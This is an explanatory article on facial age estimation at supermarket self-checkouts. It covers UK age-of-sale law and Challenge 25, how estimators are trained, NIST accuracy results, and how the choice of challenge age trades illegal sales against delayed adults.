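# Facial age estimation at the till: age-restricted sales, accuracy and regulation

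## What is an age check at a self-checkout, and what would a face estimate change?

Facial age estimation is software that infers a person's probable age from an image of their face. Several supermarkets have tried it at self-checkouts, where a customer buying wine otherwise has to wait for a member of staff. A camera takes a picture, the software estimates the customer's age, and the till either lets the sale continue or calls staff to ask for proof of age.

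The legal age is the minimum age at which the law allows someone to buy a certain product. For alcohol it is 18 in the UK and 21 in the United States. Southwark Council (2024), in its advice to London shopkeepers in the borough, lists a minimum of 16 for petrol, aerosol paint and the mildest category of fireworks. Since 29 October 2026 the minimum has been 18 for all consumer nicotine products, including pouches and vapes without nicotine, according to the Chartered Trading Standards Institute (CTSI). From 1 January 2027 UK shops will be banned from selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. Convenience Store, a trade magazine, calls this the first age-of-sale rule based on a fixed date instead of the customer's age on the day. The ban also covers herbal smoking products and cigarette papers, according to Business Companion, the trading standards guide for traders.

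The government holds that shops in England and Wales may not use age estimation for alcohol sales, even as a test, as the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA) wrote in *How digital verification services can be used to support alcohol purchases* (2026). A separate change has allowed shops there to accept digital proof of age from services on a government register since 15 September 2026, as the law firm TLT noted in *Digital age verification now in force* (2026).

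### Challenge 25

People judge teenagers' ages badly, so a shop that asked for proof of age only from customers who look under 18 would miss many 17-year-olds. The Retail of Alcohol Standards Group (RASG), a body of alcohol retailers, responded with a margin of safety, which its *Challenge 25* page calls a "buffer zone". Staff ask anyone who looks under 25, the challenge age, to prove that they are at least 18. The challenge age doesn't change who may buy alcohol, so a 19-year-old with a passport can still buy wine.

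The scheme began in 2006 as Challenge 21. According to RASG's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the results were good, and in 2009 the national retailers moved to Challenge 25 because they believed a wider margin would be more effective. Pubs and restaurants mostly stayed at 21. In England and Wales, every licensed premises must by law have an age policy that requires proof of age from, at a minimum, anyone who appears to be under 18. Challenge 25 is a voluntary way to meet this requirement, unless the premises' licence includes it as a condition. In Scotland, Challenge 25 is compulsory.

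Many shops now apply the same rule to tobacco, knives, lottery tickets and painkillers. RASG recommends it even for products with an age limit of 12 or 16, so that staff have only one number to remember. The margin is therefore seven years for alcohol and nine for petrol. A shop in the United States that challenged at 25 would have a margin of four years. For tobacco in the UK, the margin will shrink every year because the people barred by the 2027 rule will stay barred as they grow older. The eldest of them turn 25 on 1 January 2034. From then on, a shop that still challenged at 25 would sell tobacco without an ID check to some customers who look their age but are barred from buying it.

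### A purchase today

A customer scans a bottle of wine. The till's product list marks it as restricted, so the till holds the sale and signals for the attendant, typically with a light and a message on the screen. The attendant walks over and looks at the customer. If the customer is plainly over 25, the attendant approves the sale.

If the attendant doubts that a customer is old enough, they ask for proof. Business Companion's *Alcohol* guide recommends a passport, a photocard driving licence or a card with the hologram of PASS, the national proof-of-age scheme. The attendant compares the photograph with the customer's face, checks the date of birth, and feels the card to make sure the hologram wasn't stuck on later. Military identity cards need particular care because service personnel aged 16 and 17 also carry them. If the customer cannot prove their age, or the attendant is unsure about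 the proof, the attendant refuses the sale and, as good practice, records the refusal in a log. RASG's *Challenge 25 Training Portal* tells staff that they cannot withdraw a request for proof, and tells managers not to overrule it when the customer complains.

If the shop has chosen to accept digital proof of age, the customer can answer the same request with a phone. *Digital Proof of Age for Alcohol*, by the Association of Convenience Stores (ACS), describes two ways to do this. A member of staff can check the customer's phone with a separate device, or the customer can complete the check at the self-checkout. OfDIA requires an electronic check through a registered service rather than a glance at the phone's screen, because a convincing fake app is easy to make. Robert Botkai, a licensing solicitor writing in Forecourt Trader, expected that cashiers would no longer need to inspect the documents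 of self-checkout customers who prove their age this way. That may take a while, because ACS did not expect most shops to have the equipment when the rules changed.

### The same purchase with a face estimate

If the till has a camera and age estimation software, it still holds the sale when the customer scans the wine. If the system is set up to get consent, the screen then offers a choice between a face scan and a member of staff. If the customer picks the scan, the camera takes an image, the software estimates the customer's age, and the till compares the estimate with the challenge age. The sale goes ahead if the estimate is 25 or above. Otherwise, the till calls the attendant, who asks for proof of age in the usual way.

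Tesco and Co-op used roughly this procedure in trials that the government ran in 2022. PublicTechnology, a news site covering government technology, reported that the estimate took about two seconds. The government said the images were "not stored or shared". Another product in the trials, from the Oldham firm Innovative Technology, was a free-standing unit that worked offline and took about one second. It flashed green for customers who were clearly over 25 and red for anyone else, whom staff then had to check manually.

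The software takes over one step of the old procedure, in which an attendant looks at the customer and decides whether to ask for proof of age. It does not prove anyone's age. Even if it correctly estimates that a customer is 22, the attendant still has to come over and the customer still has to show a passport.

Age estimation infers a probable age from features such as the face, while age verification establishes age from a reliable record, such as a passport or a digital identity built on one. "Age assurance" covers both. Usage varies, however. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose tests of facial age estimation software many vendors cite, uses "age verification" for software that only classifies a face as above or below an age limit.

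Facial recognition compares a face with stored images to find out or confirm who the person is. Age estimation does not need to do this, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, makes the absence of any attempt at identification part of the definition. One shop can use both, though. The trial at Asda and Morrisons included a checkout scan that estimated age and an app that verified it by face matching. Customers registered an official identity document in the app, then took a selfie at the till for the app to match against the document.

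### Two ways of getting it wrong

L is the legal age and T is the challenge age. For alcohol in a Challenge 25 shop, L is 18 and T is 25. A false positive is a customer under L whom the software places at or above T. If it estimates that a 17-year-old is 26, for example, the sale goes through. A false negative is a customer old enough to buy whom the software places below T. If it estimates that a 31-year-old man is 23, he has to wait for the attendant and show his driving licence.

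These labels do not depend on the size of the software's error. If it had estimated the 17-year-old's age as 22, it would have been five years out, but no harm would have followed, since 22 is still below T and the attendant would have asked for proof. Conversely, a customer of 20 whom the software correctly estimates at 20 counts as a false negative, because she is old enough to buy but the till stops her anyway. By setting a margin of seven years, the shop accepts many false negatives because they do much less harm than false positives. A false negative delays an adult, or prevents the purchase if the licence is at home, while a false positive is an illegal sale to a child. Challenge 25 exists because attendants make both errors too.

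### Who is involved

The shop decides whether to install the system and, if it sells alcohol, works under a licence. The licence holder is responsible for the licence conditions, including age checks, according to the Home Office consultation paper *Alcohol licensing* (2024). The till maker builds the checkout and the mechanism that holds or releases a sale. A software vendor supplies the estimator. In the supermarket trials, the vendor was Yoti, a digital-identity company. Testing bodies such as NIST measure estimators' errors on faces of known age.

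The Home Office makes alcohol licensing policy for England and Wales, local licensing authorities can suspend or revoke a shop's licence, and the Information Commissioner enforces data protection law. Police and trading standards officers deal with illegal sales, and some police forces have already gone further than the government's position. McConvey (2026) reported in *UK police deploy ITL age estimation devices to help retailers meet alcohol rules* that police in Cumbria and Lancashire have been giving the devices to businesses that fail test purchases, in which a supervised young person tries to buy an age-restricted product.

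### Why shops want it

Supermarkets and biometric suppliers had been pressing for a change in the law before the government consulted on one, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government consults on age verification tech in alcohol sales*. They mostly want to shorten queues, save staff time and reduce the abuse that staff receive when they ask for ID.

The time staff could save depends on the technology. The Home Office's *Digital Identities and Other Technologies for Age Verification in Alcohol Purchases* (2023), an assessment of the likely costs and benefits, suggested that staff could spend less time checking the documents of customers who are over 18 but under 25. Digital proof of age could plausibly achieve this, but a face estimate with a challenge age of 25 mostly cannot, because it sends those customers to the attendant. It can instead save the attendant from walking over to approve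 a sale to a 50-year-old. That saving may well be the larger one in a busy supermarket, but the Home Office had no quantitative data on either and put no figure on the benefit.

The argument that face estimates would reduce abuse of shop staff has some basis, but the evidence is weak. In the government's statistics on crimes against businesses, 7 per cent of small retailers and 6 per cent of others named requests for ID among the most common reasons for violent crime against their staff. Supporters hope customers will accept a decision more readily from a machine than from a cashier. The Home Office could offer only anecdotes in support, from the introduction of Challenge 25, when staff could point to the policy, and it acknowledged that there was no recent evidence of such an effect. Any benefit would also be limited, because an employee must still ask anyone the camera places under 25 for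 ID and refuse the sale if they have none.

### What an age check cannot settle

Selling alcohol to a person who is drunk is an offence, as the Home Office pointed out in its response to the consultation, also titled *Alcohol licensing* (2024). An age estimate does not show whether a customer is drunk, so somebody has to notice how the customer is standing and talking.

An adult who buys alcohol for a child, known as a proxy purchase, commits an offence, and the shop has a duty to prevent such sales. An age estimate can be accurate and still fail to reveal a proxy purchase, because the face in front of the camera is the adult's. Business Companion tells staff to watch for teenagers approaching an adult outside the shop, and for a buyer who insists too strongly that the drink is for personal use. RASG adds the time of day, the products in the basket, the apparent relationship between the people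 present and any local history of under-age drinking. Staff who suspect a proxy sale will ask everyone in the group for proof of age.

Digital proof of age has the same two gaps, which is why OfDIA says that self-checkouts accepting it must not be completely unsupervised. A shop would still need an attendant with either technology.

Proxy purchase also affects how much a better check at the till could help. According to the Home Office, proxy sales replaced some of the sales that shops stopped when they introduced Challenge 25. It also cited a 2020/21 survey that asked 11- to 16-year-olds how they obtained alcohol. Of those who had obtained it, only 19 per cent said they had bought it from a shop or licensed premises. Half said they had taken it from home, 46 per cent had got it from friends, and 26 per cent had got somebody else to buy it. Children could give more than one answer.

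## How does software estimate an age from a face?

An age estimator is a series of programs. One finds the face in the camera image, another straightens it, a neural network turns the pixels into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts that list into an age. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in full. The system, SwinAge, flags people who may have given a false date of birth to Aadhaar, India's national identity programme. An estimator at a till would use much the same steps.

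### From pixels to years

SwinAge starts with a detector that finds the face and marks five points on it: the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates, shifts and scales the image until those points fall at standard positions in a square of 112 by 112 pixels. This alignment reduced the system's mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between estimated and true age, from 3.77 years to 2.94. Much of that gain probably comes from matching the format the network had already learned to process. Paplhám and Franc (2023), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, trained a separate network for each kind of alignment and found differences of less than 0.2 years.

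A usable system also needs a quality check, because a small or blurred face makes the estimate less accurate. When Paplhám and Franc cut the resolution from 256 by 256 pixels to 64 by 64, the MAE on one collection of everyday photographs rose from 4.49 years to 11.34. On police mugshots it rose only from 2.81 to 3.33. NIST lets the algorithms it tests reject an image and return an error code (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*). At a till, a rejected image would mean taking another picture or calling the attendant.

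Most of the processing happens in a neural network, which consists of layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The network outputs a list of features that summarise the face. It learns these features without being programmed to look for signs such as wrinkles. During training, software compares each estimate with the person's known age and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation* (Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka, 2019) points out that children's faces change mainly in shape and adults' mainly in skin texture, so the useful signs differ with age.

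Recent leading estimators use a vision transformer, according to *Contrastive Order Learning* (2026). This network divides the image into patches and computes how they relate to each other. SwinAge's developers took a vision transformer with 28.9 million weights from an existing network, left it unchanged, and trained only SwinAge's last 7.1 million weights to estimate age. The existing network had learned to recognise faces, so its features may well carry enough information to tell people apart, even though SwinAge never compares those features with a stored face.

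### Three ways to train the output

Training needs a formula, called the loss, that scores how wrong each output is. Suppose that a training photograph shows a 17-year-old.

In **regression**, the output is a single number, and the loss is typically half the squared error:

loss = (true age − estimate)² / 2

An estimate of 20 costs 4.5 and an estimate of 26 costs 40.5, so training concentrates on the large errors. This is a weakness if some of the recorded ages are wrong, since one mislabelled photograph can outweigh many good ones. During training, SwinAge therefore moves gradually to a loss that levels off:

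loss = 1 − exp(−(true age − estimate)² / 18)

The penalty is now 0.39 for the estimate of 20 and 0.99 for the estimate of 26, and it can never exceed 1. But training does less to correct a genuine nine-year error, which can let a 17-year-old through at a challenge age of 25.

A regression network can also report how uncertain it is. Paplhám, Franc and Moroz (2026), in *Few-Shot Personalized Age Estimation*, trained one to output an age and a standard deviation s, with this loss:

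loss = (true age − estimate)² / (2s²) + ln s

If the estimate is 20, an s of 1 gives a loss of 4.5, an s of 3 gives 1.6 and an s of 6 gives 1.9. The loss is lowest when s, the network's predicted uncertainty, matches the size of its error.

The second method replaces the single number with **ordered yes/no questions**. The network gives a probability of "yes" to each question, and the loss adds up how badly it did on all of them:

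loss = −Σ ln(probability given to the correct answer)

For a network that covers ages 15 to 20, the 17-year-old's photograph might produce these answers:

| | Older than 15? | Older than 16? | Older than 17? | Older than 18? | Older than 19? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Loss | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

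The total is about 1.7, and more than half comes from the one wrong answer. To get an age, the software counts the probabilities above 0.5 and adds the count to the lowest age, which gives 15 + 3 = 18. The answers can contradict each other, for example if a network puts someone over 30 but under 20. Cao and colleagues prevented this by using the same weights for every question and changing only a constant, so the probability of "yes" cannot rise as the age in the question rises.

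The third method trains the network to output **a probability distribution over ages**. Gao, Xing and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Label Distribution Learning With Label Ambiguity*, replaced each true age with a bell curve centred on it. The loss compares that target with the network's output:

loss = −Σ target × ln(output)

| Age | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
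| Output | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The loss here is 1.59, compared with 1.36 for a perfect match. The estimated age is 17.6, the average of the ages weighted by the output. The method helps when there are few photographs of each age, because the network also learns about neighbouring ages from every photograph.

Some newer systems combine these ideas. *Age and Gender Estimation from Face and Ocular Smartphone Images* (2026) sorts faces into eight age groups and adds a penalty that grows with the squared distance from the correct group.

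The choice of method seems to matter less than the number of papers about it suggests. Paplhám and Franc compared several specialised losses under identical conditions. Once the networks had trained on a large collection of other images, none of the losses did significantly better than ordinary classification, which treats each age as an unrelated category. The amount of that earlier training data mattered most. A better method may still help, since *Contrastive Order Learning* reported lower errors than rival methods built on the same network.

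### Where the training faces come from

Yoti, the vendor in the supermarket trials, trained its network on millions of faces labelled with month and year of birth, according to *Application for a new VPC method* (2023), which ESRB, SuperAwesome and Yoti submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. Yoti's *Age Estimation White Paper* (2023) says the faces came from people signing up for the company's apps and from collection exercises for which participants gave consent. Academic researchers mostly use whatever images they can get, such as photographs of celebrities, film stills and police mugshots. Athar and colleagues had 1.45 million enrolment photographs from Aadhaar, under Indian legislation that allows the use of residents' data to improve services and prevent fraud.

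Consent matters because few of these people were photographed for age estimation, and those photographed after an arrest had little choice. If someone later objects, a developer can delete the photograph, but its effect on the network's weights remains until the developer retrains the network. Developers usually also need a parent's agreement to use a child's photograph, which probably helps to explain why children's faces, the most useful ones for age checks at a till, are scarce.

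They are scarce in the public collections. MORPH, a widely used set of mugshots, starts at age 16, and most of the faces in APPA-REAL, another common set, are between 20 and 40. This shortage can make the software overestimate a young customer's age. Suppose a face could equally well belong to a 17-year-old or a 24-year-old, but the training set holds ten times as many 24-year-olds. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is then about 23, which is six years too high if the customer is 17. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the government's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, 2026) found that a lack of high-quality, representative data was the main barrier to better accuracy and fairness, and that the market was unlikely to solve the problem alone.

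The recorded ages also have faults. People round their age down, so someone aged 18 years and 11 months says 18. *Age Estimation And Verification (AEV) Application Programming Interface (API)* (Hanaoka, Ngan and Grother, 2025) warns that a network trained on such labels may underestimate age. The average shortfall would be about half a year, which is the safer direction of error at a till. SwinAge has a different problem, because its labels are the same declared dates of birth whose truthfulness it is supposed to check.

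Labels that record apparent age, meaning how old human raters think a person looks, can cause a more worrying fault for a shop. Such labels are easier to obtain than true ages, according to *Impact of Image Resolution on Age Estimation with DeepFace and InsightFace* (2025). But Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) noted in *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* that raters tend to overestimate the ages of young people, and a network trained on their guesses will tend to do the same.

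### Why the error cannot fall to zero

More and better data would reduce the error but not eliminate it, because people of the same age look different. Genes, health, sun and smoking affect how fast a face ages, and whether someone looks older or younger than they are cannot be determined from a single photograph.

Paplhám and colleagues tested how much it helps to know the individual by giving their network up to ten dated photographs of the same person along with the new one. With ten, the MAE on film and television stills fell from 3.81 years to 2.27. Ten photographs of other people at the same ages brought it down to 2.75, so only about half a year of the improvement came from knowing the individual. A shop has no such photographs, and to use them it would also have to know who the customer was.

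Foitos and colleagues tried to separate the uncertainty that more training data reduces from the uncertainty that it does not. As they enlarged the training set, the first kind generally shrank, while the second stayed at a standard deviation of about 4.2 years. The network learned that figure directly from human raters' votes on apparent age, so it reflects how much the raters disagreed and is not the minimum error for age estimation.

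Estimates also vary between pictures of the same person. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, and NIST ran 33 algorithms on 1,991 of the pictures. The estimate changed by one to three years on average from one picture to the next, depending on the algorithm. NIST also tested a one-minute phone video of one of its researchers. The estimates changed considerably from frame to frame even while he sat still, and more when he talked, smiled or frowned. They tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

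A till could average several frames to smooth out this jitter. The algorithms also consistently overestimated Kalina's age, often by around five years, and averaging would not have helped much with that. Hanaoka and colleagues could not explain the overestimates.

### What a till camera adds

A till camera stays in one place while customers differ in height, so it may capture one face from above and the next from below. Alignment can turn a tilted head upright, but it cannot restore the part of a face that points away from the camera, and it distorts side-facing heads. NIST measured how head turning affects age estimates using videos of 29 people, and assumed that the added error is proportional to the sine of the angle. A 30-degree turn would then add half as much error as a full profile. The videos covered turning left and right, but not the up-and-down angle that a badly placed till camera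 produces.

Shop lighting also makes estimation harder. A bright window behind the customer can leave the face dark, and ceiling lights cast shadows that may look like lines or hollows. If the customer stands well back from the screen, the face also fills fewer pixels.

Networks are less accurate on images unlike those they trained on. One of Paplhám and Franc's networks, trained on mugshots, had a mean absolute error of 2.81 years on other mugshots and 8.97 years on a collection of everyday photographs. Yoti trains mainly on phone pictures, and Biometric Update's *New ACCS evaluation of Yoti age estimation shows further accuracy gain* reported that the company thought this made a big difference to its results, because NIST's test images do not come from phones. By the same reasoning, results from phone selfies may not carry over to a camera mounted on a checkout, so a shop would want figures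 from its own tills.

Several people may be in view, such as a parent with a teenager or the next customer in the queue. NIST's tests avoid this problem by supplying images of exactly one person. Till software has to choose a face, perhaps the largest, or call the attendant whenever it finds more than one. If it chooses the wrong face, it may accurately estimate the age of someone other than the buyer.

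### Detecting photographs, masks and disguises

A presentation attack is an attempt to trick the system, for example by showing the camera a photograph or wearing a mask or disguise. An age estimator alone offers little protection because it can produce an age for a printed face as easily as for a live one. A second program therefore checks for a live person. Some detectors analyse the image for signs of a print or screen, such as unnatural texture, glare or flatness. Others require the customer to move, or use a depth or infrared sensor.

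Hanaoka (2025) told a conference in *FATE* that systems in operation usually need this kind of detection, and that it is coupled to the estimator. A detector that is too strict therefore sends genuine customers to the attendant, while one that is too lax passes a false face on to the estimator. Detectors that learn from known attacks can also miss unfamiliar ones. Disguise and cosmetics are even harder to detect, because the customer is a live person and passes a liveness check.

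Yoti's *Age Estimation White Paper* (2025) describes the company's liveness check and age estimation as "very hard to 'fool'". NIST's age tests cannot confirm this because they do not measure the effect of disguises, cosmetics or other attacks. In a shop, unlike on a website, a nearby attendant may notice a customer holding a picture up to the camera.

### On the device or on a server

The estimator can run inside the till or on a vendor's server. It needs little computing power. NIST allows one second per image on a single core of a server processor, and *MobileAgeNet* (2026) presents a lightweight estimator for mobile devices. McConvey (2026) reported in *New Incode age estimation tool processes biometrics on-device* that the vendor Incode released an on-device product in July 2026. Innovative Technology's unit had already worked offline in the UK trials.

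With local processing, the image need not leave the shop and the check still works when the internet connection fails, but the vendor has to keep every device up to date and protect it from tampering. A server is easier to update and can run a larger network, but the shop has to send it the image, and copies may end up in logs or backups. Local processing does not guarantee privacy, because the vendor can configure a device to store images or upload them later.

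Software can estimate an age without keeping the photograph, and Yoti promises in its *Facial age estimation fact sheet* (2023) to delete the image as soon as it has estimated the age. If a vendor does this reliably, it has no picture left to leak, search or reuse. Data protection law may still apply to capturing and analysing the face, however briefly the image existed. Even after the vendor deletes its copy, the shop may keep the result, the time and the till number, and its security cameras have probably filmed the customer.

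Deleting the image also means that if a 17-year-old gets through, nobody can check it to find out whether the lighting, the choice of face or the estimator caused the error.

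## How does an estimate become a decision to sell or to ask for ID?

The till needs only one comparison to turn an estimate into a decision:

release the sale if estimate ≥ T; otherwise ask for proof of age

This rule uses the challenge age, T, rather than the legal age, L, which is used only if the attendant checks a date of birth. T therefore determines both how many under-age customers get through and how many adults have to wait.

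The way software handles the threshold and rounds ages can change the effective challenge age. Some estimators return whole years, and Hanaoka and colleagues found that the yes/no function from the French developer Unissey passed people above the threshold but not those exactly at it, so its Challenge 25 was in effect a Challenge 26. Among 14- to 17-year-olds in good-quality photographs, this cut the share who passed from 10.7 to 6.1 per cent for boys and from 12.7 to 7.4 per cent for girls. Rounding can instead lower the challenge age. If the software rounds 24.6 up to 25, the shop's real challenge age is 24.5.

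### Why T has to be higher than L

A simple model shows what the margin does. It assumes that the software's errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

chance of passing = 1 − Φ((T − a − b) / s)

Here a is the customer's true age, b is the software's average error (positive if it tends to overestimate) and s is the standard deviation of the errors. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A customer of age a passes if the error is at least T − a, and the formula gives the probability of such an error. If the errors are normally distributed and b is zero, s is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error (MAE).

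An estimator with an MAE of 2.6 years and no bias has an s of about 3.26. The average 17-year-old is 17 and a half.

| Challenge age T | Chance that a customer of 17.5 passes | Chance that a customer of 30.5 has to show ID |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 44% | under 0.01% |
| 21 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| 28 | 0.06% | 22% |

With T at 18, the software would let through almost half of 17-year-olds. Raising T to 25 stops nearly all of them, and few 30-year-olds have to show ID. Raising it to 28 stops only about one percentage point more of the 17-year-olds, but more than a fifth of 30-year-olds then have to show ID, as does nearly everyone aged between 18 and T.

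Bias has the same effect as changing the threshold age, T. If the software overestimates ages by a year on average, Challenge 25 works like Challenge 24, and the share of 17-year-olds who pass rises from 1.1 to 2.3 per cent.

### Large overestimates

Real errors do not follow the model closely. The algorithm idemia-002, from the French company Idemia, had an MAE of 2.6 years for people aged 18 to 24, measured on photographs from US immigration offices. When Hanaoka and colleagues ran it on 17-year-olds, 1.9 per cent passed at T = 25 and 0.7 per cent at T = 28. The first figure is nearly twice what the model predicts, and the second is about eleven times the predicted value.

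That comparison makes the model look better than it is, because the algorithm was more accurate on younger faces. Its MAE for ages 14 to 17 was 1.7 years for boys and 1.9 for girls, and it overestimated 17-year-olds by about half a year on average. With an MAE of 1.8 and that bias, the model predicts that 0.1 per cent pass at T = 25 and about five in a million at T = 28. The measured rate at 28 was seven in a thousand (0.7 per cent). The inputs do not match perfectly, since the MAE covers four years of age and the pass rates only one, but no single value of s would fit both measured rates. A value large enough to give 0.7 per cent at T = 28 would give over 4 per cent at T = 25, more than double the measured rate.

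The errors do not follow a bell curve. Most estimates are close, but a few are far too high. Some 17-year-olds do look 28, the software may be much less accurate for some groups of people, and a few of the recorded birth dates may be wrong. Among boys aged 14 to 17, the algorithm passed 0.2 per cent at T = 25 and, after rounding, the same 0.2 per cent at T = 28. Most of the boys it placed above 25 must also have been placed above 28, so raising the threshold by three years made little difference.

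This is why MAE, the figure vendors often quote, is a poor guide for a shop. Two estimators, each tested on 1,000 customers aged 17 and a half, could both have an MAE of 2.6 years. One is wrong by exactly 2.6 years every time. The other is wrong by 2 years for 900 customers and overestimates the remaining 100 by 8 years. At T = 25, the first would make no illegal sales and the second would make 100.

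Real algorithms with a lower MAE can also pass more minors. For boys aged 14 to 17, Yoti's yoti-003 had a lower MAE than idemia-002 (1.6 years against 1.7) but passed four times as many of them at T = 25. For girls, nominder-001, from a Lithuanian developer, had a higher MAE than yoti-003 (3.9 years against 3.1) but passed fewer than half as many. In a conference talk, Hanaoka called MAE a "generic performance indicator" and gave the false positive rate as the measure for challenge-age checks.

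A shop cannot use the standard deviations in NIST's results as s in the formula either, because they describe the spread of the absolute errors, which don't show whether an estimate was too high or too low. The shop needs the measured share of 17-year-olds who pass at the T it intends to use.

A published false positive rate can include customers who are old enough to buy. In its report cards for individual algorithms, NIST (2026) counts a false positive whenever the software estimates that someone has reached a threshold age when they have not. With a threshold of 25, that includes a 20-year-old estimated to be 25 or older, even though a British shop may lawfully serve them.

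### A worked example

Suppose a shop sells alcohol to people aged 18 and over, and the law lets it rely on a face estimate. Seventeen-year-olds make 1,000 attempts to buy alcohol, and adults make another 1,000. The table applies the rates that Hanaoka and colleagues measured to these attempts, and adds an imaginary estimator that is always right.

| | Sales to 17-year-olds, T = 25 | Sales to 17-year-olds, T = 28 | Adults who must show ID, T = 25 | Adults who must show ID, T = 28 |
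|---|---|---|---|---|
| idemia-002 | 19 | 7 | 140 | 194 |
| yoti-003 | 67 | 19 | 92 | 152 |
| Perfect estimator | 0 | 0 | 130 | 185 |

The adult figures assume equal numbers of customers at every age from 18 to 71. Seven of those 54 ages are below 25, so even a perfect estimator would stop 130 adults in 1,000. Almost all of the inconvenience with idemia-002 therefore comes from the policy rather than the software's mistakes. A shop beside a university would stop a far larger share of its customers, whichever algorithm it used.

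Because yoti-003 overestimates the age of many people in their early twenties, it stops fewer adults than a perfect estimator would, but the same tendency lets 17-year-olds through. A fairer comparison uses thresholds that give the same number of illegal sales. With yoti-003 at T = 28 and idemia-002 at T = 25, the shop makes 19 sales to 17-year-olds in either case, and it asks 152 adults for ID with yoti-003 and 140 with idemia-002. That difference is much smaller than the one between 67 and 19.

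These rates are probably close to a best case. Idemia's algorithm had the lowest Challenge 25 false positive rate in its round, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*, and immigration offices are better lit than most checkouts. The figures date from August 2025, but Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that both companies were still among the leading performers in a later round.

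### Choosing T

A shop can set its challenge age according to the error it is willing to accept. For each algorithm, Hanaoka and colleagues list the challenge age at which fewer than a given share of 17-year-olds pass. To keep that share below 10 per cent, the challenge age must be 22 for idemia-002 and 24 for yoti-003. To keep it below 1 per cent, the challenge age must be 26 and 30 respectively, and across all 33 algorithms it ranges from 26 to 36.

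So the protection "Challenge 25" gives depends on the software. The number suited a rule for human staff, and there is no reason it should suit every piece of software. A shop that switches to another vendor's software, or installs a new version, may need a different T to keep the same error rate.

T also has to rise with the legal age, L. Where the legal age is 21, the underage customers most likely to pass are 20-year-olds, and at T = 25 idemia-002 passes 10 per cent of them and yoti-003 passes 24 per cent. Getting the rate below 1 per cent requires a T of 31 for idemia-002 and 33 for yoti-003. As a rough rule, adding the same number of years to the customer's age and to T leaves the pass rate unchanged. The rule works fairly well for yoti-003, which passes 6.7 per cent of 17-year-olds at T = 25 and 7.3 per cent of 20-year-olds at T = 28. It works less well for idemia-002, whose rate rises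 from 1.9 to 3.3 per cent. Hanaoka and colleagues advise using measured rates where they exist.

The shop still has to choose what error to accept. NIST does not recommend a threshold or set a minimum accuracy, because different uses have different requirements. The choice depends on how bad an illegal sale is compared with delaying an adult, and on how many adults the shop must delay to prevent one illegal sale.

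### NIST's two weighted measures

A false positive rate for 17-year-olds ignores 15-year-olds, and a shop may prefer one number that covers all under-age customers. Hanaoka and colleagues propose a weighted average that they call ineffectiveness:

ineffectiveness(T) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ FPRᵢ(T) / Σ wᵢ pᵢ, summed over the ages i below L

FPRᵢ is the false positive rate at age i, wᵢ is the share of the population of that age, and pᵢ is the likelihood that someone of that age tries to buy. The result lies between 0, where nobody under age gets through, and 1, where everybody does. Inconvenience is the matching average for adults:

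inconvenience(T) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ FNRᵢ(T) / Σ wᵢ pᵢ, summed over the ages i from L upwards

FNRᵢ is the false negative rate, the share of people of age i whom the software places below T. For adults, pᵢ is the likelihood that they use the system.

The weights can change the answer a great deal, and nobody has measured pᵢ. Hanaoka and colleagues assumed that 60 per cent of 17-year-olds would try, falling to 1.1 per cent of 13-year-olds, and they call the model ad hoc. Their printed formula does not do what they describe, however:

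printed: pᵢ = 0.6 × e^(17 − i) / e^17

as described: pᵢ = 0.6 × e^(i − 17)

The printed version makes pᵢ fall with age, so that a 14-year-old counts about 20 times as much as a 17-year-old. This seems to be more than a misprint, because the printed weights reproduce the published ineffectiveness scores at T = 25 when applied to NIST's own false positive rates by age. Those scores are 0.3 per cent for idemia-002 and 1.6 per cent for yoti-003, whereas the weights described in the paper's text would give about 1.5 and 5.4 per cent. A shop that relied on the published scores would underestimate its problem by a factor of three to five, because the scores give so much weight to 14-year-olds, who rarely pass and, under the paper's assumption, rarely try.

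The inconvenience scores do not have this fault, since they give every adult age the same weight. Hanaoka and colleagues count customers between 18 and T in full because, they argue, the challenge policy exists only to make up for imperfect technology. One could argue instead that these customers should expect to show ID and that the measure should discount them. Counting them in full is fair to the 20-year-old who has to find her passport, but the score is then a poor measure of the software's quality unless one first subtracts what a perfect estimator would score.

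Neither measure means much without the other. An algorithm called viante-000 sent only 3.6 per cent of adults for ID at T = 25, but it also passed 37 per cent of 17-year-olds.

### Trying again

A 17-year-old whom the till refuses may take off his cap and try again, or come back tomorrow. If each try were independent, with a chance p of passing, his chance of at least one success in n tries would be:

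1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With idemia-002 at T = 25, p is 1.9 per cent, so if his tries were independent, three would give him a 5.6 per cent chance and ten would give him 17.5 per cent. But tries by the same person are not independent. The estimates from Noah Kalina's self-portraits suggest that part of the error comes from the face and stays the same, while the rest changes with the picture.

Young customers of the same age can therefore have very different chances of passing without ID. Suppose the part of the error that varies from picture to picture has a standard deviation of 1.5 years. A customer aged 17 and a half whose estimates average 17.5 will practically never reach 25, however often he tries. If his estimates average 22.5, he has about a 5 per cent chance on each try, which rises to 14 per cent for passing at least once in three tries and 39 per cent in ten. If they average 27, he will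 nearly always pass at the first attempt.

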